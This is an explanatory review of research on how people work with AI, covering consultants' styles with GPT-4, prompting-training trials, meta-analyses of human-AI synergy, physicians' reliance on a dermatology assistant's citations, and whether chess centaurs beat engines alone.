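Open-ended work gives people more ways to direct a model. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, describe how 244 employees of the Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 on a business case. The consultants had to recommend which of a fictional company's brands deserved investment and defend the choice in a memo to its chief executive. The researchers read through nearly 5,000 exchanges and sorted the consultants into three styles:

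- *Cyborgs* (60%) worked with the model at every stage, breaking up the task, challenging the replies and asking it to check itself.
- *Centaurs* (14%) did the analysis themselves and used the model for selected jobs. In an example from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, a consultant asked GPT-4 how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in Excel.
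- *Self-automators* (27%) gave the model almost the whole task, and 44% of them submitted its output unchanged.

"Centaur" is a narrower term here than in chess, where it means any player who consults an engine and decides the moves. The centaurs recommended the right brand most often. Their memos were about as persuasive as the cyborgs', and both groups' memos were more persuasive than the self-automators'. Some cyborgs asked the model to check its work, but it gave a confident justification for a wrong answer and they accepted it.

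The consultants chose their own styles, so these results don't show that working like a centaur makes people more accurate. Those who already knew how to solve the case had less reason to ask the AI for more than a formula. There were also only about 34 centaurs. The same caution applies to the claim that centaurs deepened their business knowledge while self-automators learned nothing, which, according to Walsh's *3 ways to use AI*, relies partly on what consultants said in interviews afterwards.

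The choice of case also favoured the centaurs. It appears to be the harder of two assignments in a larger experiment described in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026). The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if a consultant simply gave it the instructions and files, because crucial details were hidden in the interview notes. On such a case, people who rely less on the model should be right more often, whether or not they are good at directing it. On a case that GPT-4 could solve, the self-automators might have done as well as the rest in much less time.

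Dell'Acqua and colleagues assigned 758 consultants either to the brand case or to product-development tasks that suited GPT-4. Within each group, they randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short training in prompting, given through videos and documents.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product tasks: quality (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
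| Brand case: correct answer | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: coherence of the memo (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |

On the product tasks, the consultants who had done worse without AI gained the most from it, as in the ChatBench data. In a trial in Kenya, however, weaker entrepreneurs tended to do worse with AI advice. The two GPT-4 groups on the brand case had 125 and 119 members, 244 in total. If these are the people Candelon and colleagues sorted by style, about half had seen the prompting overview, which could have influenced the style they chose.

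### Can people learn to direct AI better?

The last two columns of the table show a randomised test of training, since both groups had the same GPT-4 tool. On the product tasks, the overview raised quality by 0.18 points on the ten-point scale, a small but statistically significant gain that was about a seventh of what access to GPT-4 had added. On the brand case, the trained consultants finished almost five minutes sooner and wrote slightly more coherent memos, but were correct 11 percentage points less often. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 22 points worse to 1 point better, so the harm isn't certain. One plausible explanation is that the overview taught consultants how to get more out of GPT-4, and they then relied on it more in a case where it was wrong.

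Other trials have measured the prompts instead of the finished work. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned students in a compulsory introductory programming course to different kinds of instruction in writing prompts that would help them learn. These ranged from a brief reminder to an exercise in which students chose the parts of a good prompt, wrote one and got automated feedback. Brief instruction improved the students' prompts. Students took the first test at home with chatbots available, so some could have had a chatbot write the prompts for them. They took a later test, five weeks after the instruction, with pencil and paper in an exam room, which ruled this out. A better prompt on paper is evidence of learning, but it might not get the student a better result.

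*The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering*, by Feuerriegel and Shrestha, examined finished work and found mixed benefits from training. Journalists wrote short texts with a language model before and after a course on prompting. After the course, they felt more expert but found the model less helpful. Practice could account for part of any change between the two rounds.

*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of training among 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, all of whom had Microsoft's Copilot. One group learned Copilot's features and basic prompting. The other learned to treat it as a "thought partner" instead of a search engine, and practised refining its answers over several turns. Everyone then wrote a response to concerns about AI at the company. The thought-partner training was associated with higher scores, but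 only among the best documents.

Even that result is uncertain. The whole thought-partner group attended in the afternoon and the comparison group in the morning, so the time of day could have caused the difference. Only 210 of the 388 employees produced a document that the researchers could analyse. GPT-4o-mini graded the documents, and its scores were sensitive to their length. The afternoon group had also just spent half an hour on a different experiment, in which pairs had to talk through a plan over video and have Copilot draft it from the transcript. Those pairs produced fewer and worse documents than pairs who worked however they liked. But many never connected, and only 37 people used Copilot together as intended, so the poor results are weak evidence of how the method would perform if people could follow it.

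## Do a person and an AI together beat the better of the two?

In published experiments, a person and an AI together do worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, though people tend to do better with an AI than without one. Much of the evidence from before chatbots became common is in the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, the source of the hotel-review and bird examples. Their search covered January 2020 to June 2023 and returned 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. Each paper had to describe an original experiment, report scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, and give enough detail to calculate how much the scores varied. The 74 papers contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons, because many experiments tested several versions of the AI or measured performance in several ways.

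Some experiments counted correct answers, while others timed people or rated the quality of a text, so the reviewers couldn't simply average the raw differences. They used *Hedges' g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations:

g = c × (average score of the pairs − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation of individual scores

The baseline for synergy is the better partner working alone, and the baseline for uplift is people working alone. The factor c is slightly below 1 and corrects for small samples' tendency to exaggerate differences. In the invented example, pairs scored 76% and the AI alone 80%. That 4-point gap would give a g of about −0.4 if the standard deviation were 10 points and about −0.2 if it were 20. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

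Average synergy was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) and average uplift was +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, an uplift of 0.64 means the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. That figure may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger uplift, which often happens when small studies with weak results go unpublished. The synergy figures showed no such pattern, although choosing the better partner after seeing the scores biases synergy slightly downwards.

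### Which partner was stronger

The results differed greatly between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that chance explains only about 2% of the variation in synergy, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular job. Two features of the experiments explain some of the rest:

| | Comparisons | Synergy (g) | Uplift (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human better alone | 121 | +0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) | +0.40 |
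| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | +0.74 |
| Creating something | 34 | +0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | +0.52 |
| Making a decision | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | +0.65 |

When people were the stronger partner, working with the AI usually improved their results. When the AI was stronger, the two together did much better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. The AI was stronger in two thirds of the comparisons, which largely explains the negative average. If researchers had chosen tasks on which each side was stronger half the time, the same two results would have averaged about −0.04.

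The reviewers suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Another, simpler reason is that the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Someone who ignores the AI gets the same score they would get alone, so they lose nothing if they are better than the AI but miss out on its higher score if they are worse.

Pairs had better results on creation tasks, such as writing a text or some code, than on decisions, such as choosing a diagnosis from a list. Only 34 comparisons involved creation, and their average effect could be zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think that an AI can take over the routine parts of creative work, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then chose between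 their answers. The split by task may also overlap with the split by which partner was stronger. On creation tasks, pairs beat the AI alone by 1.07 and people alone by only 0.52, so people were probably the stronger partner in many of them.

On these measures, the reviewers note, using a person alone or an AI alone would have been better on average. According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a referee of an early version objected that people stay involved in radiology or bail decisions because of rare and serious errors, and an average score doesn't show whether they catch them. The published review accepts this point and recommends scores that weight errors by how serious they are. Some experiments have measured whether people do catch the AI's errors.

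### Feedback and newer models

Most of these experiments predate chatbots. The AI was typically a program trained for one task, and it showed each participant a recommendation that they could accept or reject. In 65 of the comparisons, the researchers simulated the AI's answers rather than using a working AI.

The participants also had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026; first posted December 2025) re-examined all 74 papers. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback. Average synergy was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, and Berger and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69). The difference was larger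 when the AI also explained its recommendations, with a synergy of 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) with feedback and −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) without it.

An explanation is plausibly more useful to someone who can check whether the AI's reasoning tends to lead to right answers. But no study in the review assigned feedback at random, so other features of the ten studies could explain the difference. One study supplied 36 of the 98 comparisons that included feedback, and its designers had deliberately chosen an AI about as accurate as the participants, which by itself makes synergy easier to achieve. The results stayed in the same direction when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features one at a time, but that doesn't rule out several features acting together.

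In the 2024 review, average synergy rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to +0.11 for those from the first half of 2023. That improvement did not continue in the newer experiments that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), all of which used generative AI such as chatbots. As of October 26, 2026, their data contained 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Uplift was 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) and synergy was −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out 8 unusual experiments brought synergy to −0.20, close to the 2024 review's overall figure.

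Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI alone, so fewer than a tenth of them could show synergy. The new review also includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models in it are probably old by now. AI agents searched for papers, selected them and extracted the data. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and an auditing model from a different developer checked the data from 30 papers and found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. These checks are small, but the two reviews share almost no studies and reached the same conclusion by different methods, so errors by the agents are unlikely to have produced the result.

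### Adopting correct advice and resisting wrong advice

A pair can do worse than its better member even if the person is fairly good at telling right advice from wrong. To see why, suppose that a person answers a question alone, then sees the AI's answer and makes a final choice. Let B be the share of questions that both get right at first, A the share that only the AI gets right, and H the share that only the person gets right. The person alone scores B + H, and the AI alone scores B + A. The joint score is

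Joint = B + a × A + r × H

Here a is the adoption rate, the share of questions in group A on which the person switches to the AI's correct answer. The resistance rate, r, is the share of questions in group H on which the person keeps their own correct answer. Schemmer and colleagues defined these rates in 2023 as "relative AI reliance" and "relative self-reliance", and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions. Reliance is how far a person follows the AI's advice, right or wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. Over-reliance lowers r, and under-reliance lowers a.

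The formula assumes that people keep an answer when both are right and stay wrong when both are wrong. Subtracting each solo score from it gives

Uplift = a × A − (1 − r) × H

Synergy, if the AI is stronger = r × H − (1 − a) × A

For uplift, people must adopt more correct answers than they give up. For synergy with a stronger AI, the number of AI mistakes they avoid must exceed the number of correct AI answers they reject. The second condition is hard to meet when A is much larger than H, because the AI makes few mistakes to avoid and gives many correct answers that people might reject.

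In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) published the counts needed to work this out. They built an assistant called CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and links its answers to the passages it used. In this study it ran on Meta's Llama-4 Scout. Forty-six physicians who see patients with skin conditions each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in all. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and its sources, and could then change their own answer.

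The physicians were right on 521 decisions (70.8%) before they saw CORA's answer and 608 (82.6%) afterwards, and 37 of the 46 improved. The paper's counts imply that CORA alone was right on 644 (87.5%), and that the physicians would have been right on 692 (94.0%) if they had always picked the right answer when either they or CORA had it. Seeing CORA's answer therefore raised the physicians' accuracy by about 12 points (the uplift), but they still scored about 5 points below CORA alone (a synergy of about −5).

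The same counts show where the answers were won and lost:

| Before the physician saw CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 467 |
| Only CORA right | 171 | 110 |
| Only the physician right | 48 | 31 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | 736 | 608 |

The adoption rate was 110 out of 171, or 64.3%, and the resistance rate was 31 out of 48, or 64.6%. The formula gives

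473 + 0.643 × 171 + 0.646 × 48 = 614

That is six more than the real total, because on six questions a physician abandoned a correct answer that CORA had agreed with.

The physicians had some ability to tell CORA's correct answers from its mistakes. Their rates of adopting correct answers and resisting mistakes add up to 129%, which, as with the ChatBench users, is more than the 100% that blind choice would give. But they avoided only 31 of CORA's mistakes and turned down 61 of its correct answers. To match CORA alone at the same resistance rate, they would have had to adopt about 82% of its correct answers.

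Nobody told the physicians how often CORA was right, and they also got no feedback on their answers. Even with feedback, sixteen questions would have been too few to learn much from. A physician who knew that CORA was right in 78% of the cases where exactly one of the two was right might have deferred to it more often.

The physicians all looked at each question twice, which could have raised their scores even without CORA's help. The study had no comparison group to test this. However, the physicians corrected none of the 44 answers that both they and CORA had got wrong, which suggests that reconsidering did little by itself. But those questions were probably harder than the rest, and CORA's wrong answer may have made them harder still.

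The referee's argument for keeping people involved depends on the resistance rate, r. These physicians caught about two thirds of the errors they would have avoided on their own, and on 17 questions CORA led them to abandon the right answer. A hospital that cares most about such errors would want to know r separately, because the overall gain of 12 points is a poor guide to it.

### Citations that seem to support the answer

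Before they made a final choice, the physicians rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer. The adoption and resistance rates changed sharply with these ratings:

| | Adopted correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one passage seemed to support the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| No passage seemed to support it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

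Physicians mostly followed CORA when a passage seemed to support its answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. Sources were still a useful clue, since on questions that three physicians had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time if most of them found a supporting passage and 65.8% if they didn't. But a passage can be about the right disease or drug without showing that the answer is correct, and Chanda and colleagues think the physicians did not reliably notice the difference.

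Physicians may also have been too suspicious when they found no support. In 75 such cases, only one of the two had been right, and CORA was the one in 50 of them. The physicians ended up right in 40 of the 75, so they would have done better to follow CORA every time. But that would have meant accepting all 25 of its errors, which a doctor might reasonably refuse to do.

The resistance rates come from only 23 and 25 decisions, and the interval for the 34.8% rate is 17% to 53%. The researchers also did not vary the quality of the citations. A physician who already found CORA's answer convincing may have rated its sources more generously, so the rating may be a result of the trust rather than its cause.

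An older experiment provides stronger evidence that supporting material can have this effect, because it did vary what people saw. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, showed people an AI's recommendations with or without explanations. Explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct, and didn't improve joint accuracy. The study also supplied 36 of the comparisons with feedback in the re-analysis by Berger and colleagues. Feedback may help people use explanations, but it evidently wasn't enough to make these ones useful.

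### One-way advice and working together

Bansal and colleagues did find synergy. Their participants judged whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative, or answered reasoning questions from the law school admission test (LSAT). These are the older data on fixed advice that Riedl and Weidmann compared with ChatBench. They cover 1,621 people, some of whom worked alone while the rest saw the AI's answer, with its confidence and usually an explanation. All figures are percentages correct, or changes in percentage points compared with people alone:

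| | Human alone | AI alone | Joint | Change where the AI was right | Change where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 87.7 | 84.0 | 91.2 | +6.3 | −10.9 |
| Beer reviews | 81.5 | 84.0 | 88.9 | +11.3 | −13.2 |
| LSAT questions | 58.2 | 65.0 | 69.3 | +24.7 | −14.2 |

On all three tasks, the joint score is between 3 and 5 points above the better partner's. But people gained only where the AI was right, and the joint score was higher overall because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong. On the book reviews, the same gains and losses would have cancelled out if the AI had been right about 63% of the time instead of 84%. Riedl and Weidmann calculate that people achieved between 21% and 38% of the extra accuracy they would have gained by choosing perfectly. The LSAT result is less certain than the other two because it rests on only 20 questions. When the researchers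 allowed for the chance that other LSAT questions would have given a different result, the 4.2-point advantage had an interval from −2.1 to 9.9.

People also differed in how readily they deferred to the AI, and on the beer reviews and LSAT questions this varied almost as much as their judgement did. Someone who usually defers to the AI will therefore look skilled on a test where the AI is accurate and careless on one where it isn't.

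The formula doesn't account for answers that neither partner had at the start, which are more likely to come from conversation than from fixed advice. Using the ChatBench data, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that on questions the person and the chatbot would each probably have got wrong alone, pairs did 4.6 points better (0.9 to 8.1) than if the more accurate partner had answered every question. For people with above-average collaborative ability, the estimate was 7.0 points (0.2 to 13.5) above a perfect choice between two independent answers. The lower end of the second range is close to zero, and both estimates rely on a statistical model of what people would have scored alone. The comparison with fixed advice is also imperfect because the two datasets differ in their questions, participants and AI.

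Another option is to divide the work so that nobody has to choose between two complete answers. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that did this:

- Physical therapists reviewed an analysis of each patient and corrected it before the AI made the assessment. This combination was right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for the therapists and 87% for the AI.
- An AI classified the images that it expected to get right more often than a person would, and passed the rest to people. Together they scored 84%, against 67% for people and 75% for the AI. Here the AI decided which tasks the person got.
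- People edited summaries that an AI had written. The results scored 5.5 out of 7, which was better than the AI's own 4.7 but worse than the 5.8 for summaries that people wrote from scratch.

Three experiments are too few to show whether dividing the work helps in general. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues again found higher synergy when the person and the AI had separate jobs. But they tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and they present the finding as an idea to test in future experiments.

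Groups that mixed people and AI clearly beat groups of only people or only AI at a creative guessing game in *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (Li, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026). Players tried to guess a hidden word, such as "satellite", and scored more points for guesses closer to it in meaning. Each game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and each round's player saw the best guess from earlier rounds. Some games had a different person in every round, some had only Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the mixed games had either a person or Gemini, chosen at random for each round.

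The main measure was the best score reached so far, averaged over the rounds. Mixed groups averaged 87.8, compared with 65.3 for Gemini alone, and also did significantly better than groups of people. Gemini nearly always guessed words close to the hint, even when the hint was poor. People were more willing to abandon a poor hint and try something unrelated, which gave Gemini a better place to start. Gemini's own scores rose a lot in the mixed groups, while people's hardly changed.

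Part of the gain came from mixing different players. Groups of Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 averaged 72.8, better than either model alone but well below the groups that included people. Changing the prompt or making Gemini's guesses more random didn't improve the AI-only groups. Li and colleagues used one-word guesses and older models, and a newer model might be less likely to stay near a bad hint.

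The advantage over groups of people was mainly speed, since those groups had caught up by the last two rounds. Nobody told the players that an AI might be involved, and they could not give it instructions or reject its answers. They influenced Gemini only through their best guesses, which became part of its next prompt.

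## Did humans with chess engines really play better than engines alone?

Humans with chess engines probably did play better than engines alone between 2005 and 2008, but engines had mostly caught up by 2014. This is the best-known claim that people can improve on a machine stronger than any of them. If the claim is true, chess differs from the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, in which people working with a stronger AI did worse on average than the AI alone.

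### From León to ZackS

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year, in León, Spain, he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov played a match in which each could consult an engine and a database of past games, a format they called advanced chess. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. With engines, they drew 3–3. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov explains that the engines saved both players from tactical blunders, which cancelled his advantage in calculation. Because neither man played against an engine, the match doesn't show whether a human with an engine plays better than an engine alone.

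Freestyle chess lets a team use any number of people, computers and programs. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi and the German magazine *Computer-Schach und Spiele* ran eight PAL/CSS freestyle tournaments online between 2005 and 2008, and engines could also play alone. Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won in June 2005 under the name ZackS. They had US ratings of 1685 and 1398, and used three computers and four engines, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). In the final, they won 2.5 to 1.5 against a grandmaster who had computers and a colleague rated above 2600.

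Chess ratings predict results. On the Elo scale, a player rated d points below an opponent should score, counting a draw as half a point,

Expected share of the points = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

A chess player rated 100 points below an opponent is expected to score 36%, and one rated 1,000 points below is expected to score 0.3%. The two amateurs who played as ZackS were rated about 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters, so they owed most of their success to the engines, but their opponents had engines too. Kasparov concluded that "Weak human + machine + better process was superior to a strong computer alone", and also to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process.

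Kasparov based this on one tournament, whose final lasted four games. Two equally good teams that draw half their games would still produce a winner in about 73% of four-game matches, so the final is weak evidence that ZackS was better. ZackS also came through a qualifier and the earlier rounds, which makes luck a less likely explanation. But nobody measured the team's process. Kasparov inferred that it was better because ZackS had won without the strongest players or the most powerful computers.

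*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that a centaur team also consistently finished first in the later tournaments. First places are a poor measure of whether centaurs played better, though, because if most entrants are centaurs, a centaur will usually win even without any advantage.

### Comparing the moves

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist, looked at the moves instead of the results. For the University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he used the engine Stockfish 4, released in August 2013, to judge 4,374 performances. Each performance was one entrant's games in an event or in part of a long match. Of these, 850 came from the PAL/CSS tournaments, and most of the rest came from engines playing each other. He used two main measures:

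- *Move matching* is the percentage of moves that are the same as Stockfish's first choice.
- *Average error* is how much worse, in Stockfish's judgement, the moves were than its own choices. Engines count this in pawns, so an error of 1.00 is like giving away a pawn.

Regan compared freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008, in which humans could use engines, with about the same number of performances by engines alone. If the two groups had been equally good, each would have taken about 50 of the top 100 places. Freestyle performances took 85 when ranked by move matching, but slightly fewer than their expected share when ranked by average error.

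A player can match Stockfish's moves more often than another player and still play worse. Suppose one player chooses Stockfish's move nine times out of ten and loses a pawn on the tenth, for an average error of 0.10 pawns per move. Another player matches only six times out of ten, but the other four moves are each just 0.02 pawns worse than Stockfish's choice, for an average error of 0.008 pawns.

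How often a player matches the engine's choice also depends on the position. If only one move avoids disaster, every strong player finds it and matches the engine. *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (Regan, Biswas and Zhou, 2014) found that freestyle teams reached more of these forcing positions than engines did. It estimated that a player rated 3050 would match the engine's choice 65.0% of the time in positions from freestyle finals and 59.5% of the time in positions from engine games of the same period. Freestyle teams could therefore have a higher match rate without choosing better moves.

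A team can also match the judging engine's moves more often because it used a similar engine. Regan's earlier version of the study used Rybka 3, and many freestyle teams had played with older versions of Rybka. He switched to Stockfish 4 to reduce this bias. Some bias could remain, because a team that played whichever move several engines agreed on would tend to match Stockfish too. Stockfish also rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, so it may have marked some moves as mistakes when they were better than its own choice.

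The average-error result could be unfair to the freestyle teams. The engine games with the smallest errors came from CEGT, a testing group that gave each engine two hours for its first 40 moves. Freestyle teams had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game, plus 15 to 30 seconds per move.

Regan and colleagues also estimated ratings from the quality of the moves in three freestyle finals and in games between leading engines. The ranges are two standard errors either side:

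| | All moves | Without moves after the 60th |
|---|---|---|
| Engines alone, 2007–08 | 2985 (2954–3016) | 3056 (3023–3088) |
| Freestyle finals, 2007–08 | 3106 (3078–3133) | 3112 (3084–3141) |
| Engines alone, 2013 | 3083 (3062–3105) | 3096 (3072–3120) |

The freestyle teams' lead of 121 rating points predicts a score of about 67% against the engines of their time. Much of that lead came from the long endings in the engine games. Without those endings, the lead is 56 points, which predicts a score of 58%. By 2013, engines playing alone on personal computers were about as good as the freestyle finalists had been.

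### Chess skill and centaur skill

If ZackS won through a better process, ordinary chess skill should matter less in centaur games. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) tested this by following 112 players across conventional, centaur and engine tournaments. In an engine tournament, people choose and tune the programs but don't take part in the games.

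Chess skill barely predicted centaur results. In conventional games, a player rated 183 points higher (one standard deviation) was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In 905 centaur games, a higher rating made no detectable difference to the chance of winning, and its association with avoiding defeat was less than a quarter as strong as in conventional games. The rating of the player's engine didn't predict results either, probably because everyone could get a good engine cheaply or for free.

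Players' earlier centaur results did predict their later ones. Players whose record was one standard deviation better were 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a centaur game. Predicting results from results is somewhat circular, so Krakowski and colleagues also counted how many different engines each player had used before. Players who had used more engines lost less often.

This resembles the ChatBench finding that solo ability only partly predicts how well people work with a chatbot, but the link appears to be weaker in chess. Part of the reason may be that 54% of centaur games were draws, compared with 39% of conventional games, which left fewer wins and losses for skill to explain. Krakowski and colleagues also found no relation between a player's rating and centaur ability, but they compared players with themselves at different times. Their result suggests that people who improved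 at chess didn't become better centaurs. It is weaker evidence about whether a grandmaster would make a better centaur than an amateur.

All the centaurs in these games played other centaurs. The results therefore show that some people directed engines better than others, but not that any centaur played better than an engine alone.

Shoresh and Loewenstein did measure synergy, but with programs in place of people. One partner was Maia, a program that imitates human players and plays at a rating of about 1900. The other was Leela, which learned entirely by playing against itself. The first experiment used a version of Leela about as strong as Maia. Whenever they proposed different moves, a third program, the "manager", chose one of them. Each combination played 1,000 games against a weak version of Stockfish:

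| Who chose the moves | Share of the points |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35.2% |
| Maia alone | 40.0% |
| Both, with a strong chess engine as manager | up to 50.1% |
| Both, with a manager trained on which partner did better in which positions | 54.4% |
| Both, with a manager that could simulate the opponent's replies | 79.9% |

At its strongest setting, the expert engine would have scored 94% if it had played its own moves. But as a manager choosing between the moves Maia and Leela suggested, it did worse than a program that was given only the board and not the suggestions. Shoresh and Loewenstein think the expert evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, when the weaker Maia and Leela had to.

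This supports Kasparov's idea that knowing one's tools can matter more than knowing chess. But the benefit shrank when one partner was much stronger. With better versions of Leela, both managers still achieved some synergy in the least unequal team but none in the two more unequal ones. Only the manager that could simulate the opponent still found large gains there, and a real player doesn't have that information. By 2005, engines were already stronger than people, so human centaurs were unequal teams too. ZackS probably didn't win by replacing the engines' moves with their own, but they could tell an engine where to look further, which the simulated managers could not do.

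### Other explanations for the centaurs' lead

Several things besides a person's judgement during the game could have made freestyle teams better than engines:

- **Several engines.** ZackS used four. If engines make different mistakes, a program that compared their suggestions might gain some of the same advantage without a person.
- **Hardware.** In the 2007–08 engine games that Regan and colleagues rated, each engine ran on one processor core. Freestyle teams could use several computers. This can't explain everything, since ZackS finished ahead of Hydra, a chess supercomputer, with three ordinary machines.
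- **Prepared openings.** A team could study its next opponent and prepare moves in advance. That is a form of human direction, but an engine supplied with the same preparation would benefit from it too.
- **Time.** Engines play better when they have longer to calculate, and the events differ in how long they allowed. In Regan's data, this favoured the engines.
- **Self-selection.** Nobody assigned people at random to play as centaurs. Those who kept entering were probably the ones who were good at it, and the finals included only teams that had qualified.
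- **Few direct games.** The fairest test would be a long match between a centaur and an engine with the same hardware, openings and time. None of these studies includes one.

### The Freestyle Battle of 2014

The closest thing to a direct test is a tournament with 30 entrants, a $20,000 prize fund and a time limit of 90 minutes plus 15 seconds per move. Before each game, entrants could choose to play as a centaur (a human using an engine) or let an engine play alone. The tournament's director reported results after 18 of the 29 rounds in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014). In 96 games between centaurs and engines, the centaurs won 24, drew 59 and lost 13, scoring 55.7% of the points.

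The centaurs had also played White, who moves first, in 54 of those games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, so with equal numbers of each they would have scored about 54%, which corresponds to a lead of about 30 Elo points. Treating the games as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 60% for that score, so the centaurs may have had no advantage.

Hardware seems to have mattered. One private engine, Cryptic, ran on machines with 16 or 20 processor cores and broke even against the centaurs, with 4 wins, 4 losses and 22 draws. The centaurs' whole lead came from games against other engines. Openings also mattered, since the centaurs won 20 of their 24 games with White. Nickel concluded that their advantage came mainly from exploiting the opening and almost vanished when they gained nothing there.

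One game shows how a person could help an engine or fail to. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, had a winning queen move, but he trusted several engines that rated it as roughly a draw and played something else. In later tests, Houdini took 80 minutes to suggest the winning move and Stockfish took three minutes. But if someone entered that move and the next few obvious ones by hand, Stockfish found the key idea, a rook sacrifice, in about half a minute. A player who suspected that the attack was promising could therefore have found the answer much sooner by directing the engine to it. Günes's opponent had noticed the winning move in the analysis by a third engine, Komodo.

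Engines also lose calculating time when people operate them. A centaur has to enter moves and compare programs, while an engine left alone keeps calculating during the opponent's turn and doesn't make operating mistakes. Regan and colleagues found in a preliminary analysis of the tournament that people using engines still made the games more forcing, but possibly no longer played better than the latest engines alone.

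Some centaurs were still consistently good. Anson Williams and his helpers won the 2014 Freestyle Battle with 20.5 points from 29 games, a point more than anyone else (The Week in Chess, *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014*, 2014). Williams had already won a PAL/CSS tournament and an advanced chess event in 2007. These repeated wins are better evidence of skill than ZackS's single upset, although most of Williams's opponents were other centaurs.

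### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess is played remotely over months or years, and its international federation, the ICCF, allows engines. It therefore shows what happens when everyone has a strong engine and plenty of time. Decisive games have almost disappeared. In *Not all draws are the same* (2025), Nickel puts the share of draws at around 98% in many tournaments:

| | Games drawn |
|---|---|
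| Conventional games in the data of Krakowski and colleagues | 39% |
| Centaur games in the same data | 54% |
| Centaur against centaur, Freestyle Battle 2014 | 72.5% |
| Engine games in the data of Krakowski and colleagues | 77% |
| Many correspondence tournaments, 2025 | about 98% |

Wins also became rarer in world championship finals. Hans Berliner won the 5th with 12 more wins than losses, before players had useful engines. Aleksandr Dronov won the 27th with three wins and 13 draws, and five players drew all 16 of their games, according to the standings in *27th Correspondence World Championship Tournament*. Jon Edwards won the 32nd with only two wins, one of which came from an opponent's clerical error, as Edwards (2023) reports in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*.

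In the 33rd ICCF World Championship final, the first 55 games to finish were all draws. A month later there were nine wins, but only because Dronov had died and his opponents received the points, as players noted in a forum thread started by Uski (2023), *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*. Time forfeits also distorted the final of an ICCF Chess 960 world cup that ended in June 2026, according to KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026). Chess 960 shuffles the starting position, which makes prepared openings much less useful.

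People could still be improving the engines' play even with a draw rate of 98%. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, wrote that proper play by both sides ought to end in a draw. If he was right, even a perfect player can't beat an opponent who makes no serious mistakes. That puts a ceiling on the score, so a person could improve many moves without winning another game. Whether human direction also loses its effect outside chess may depend on whether the task has a similar ceiling.

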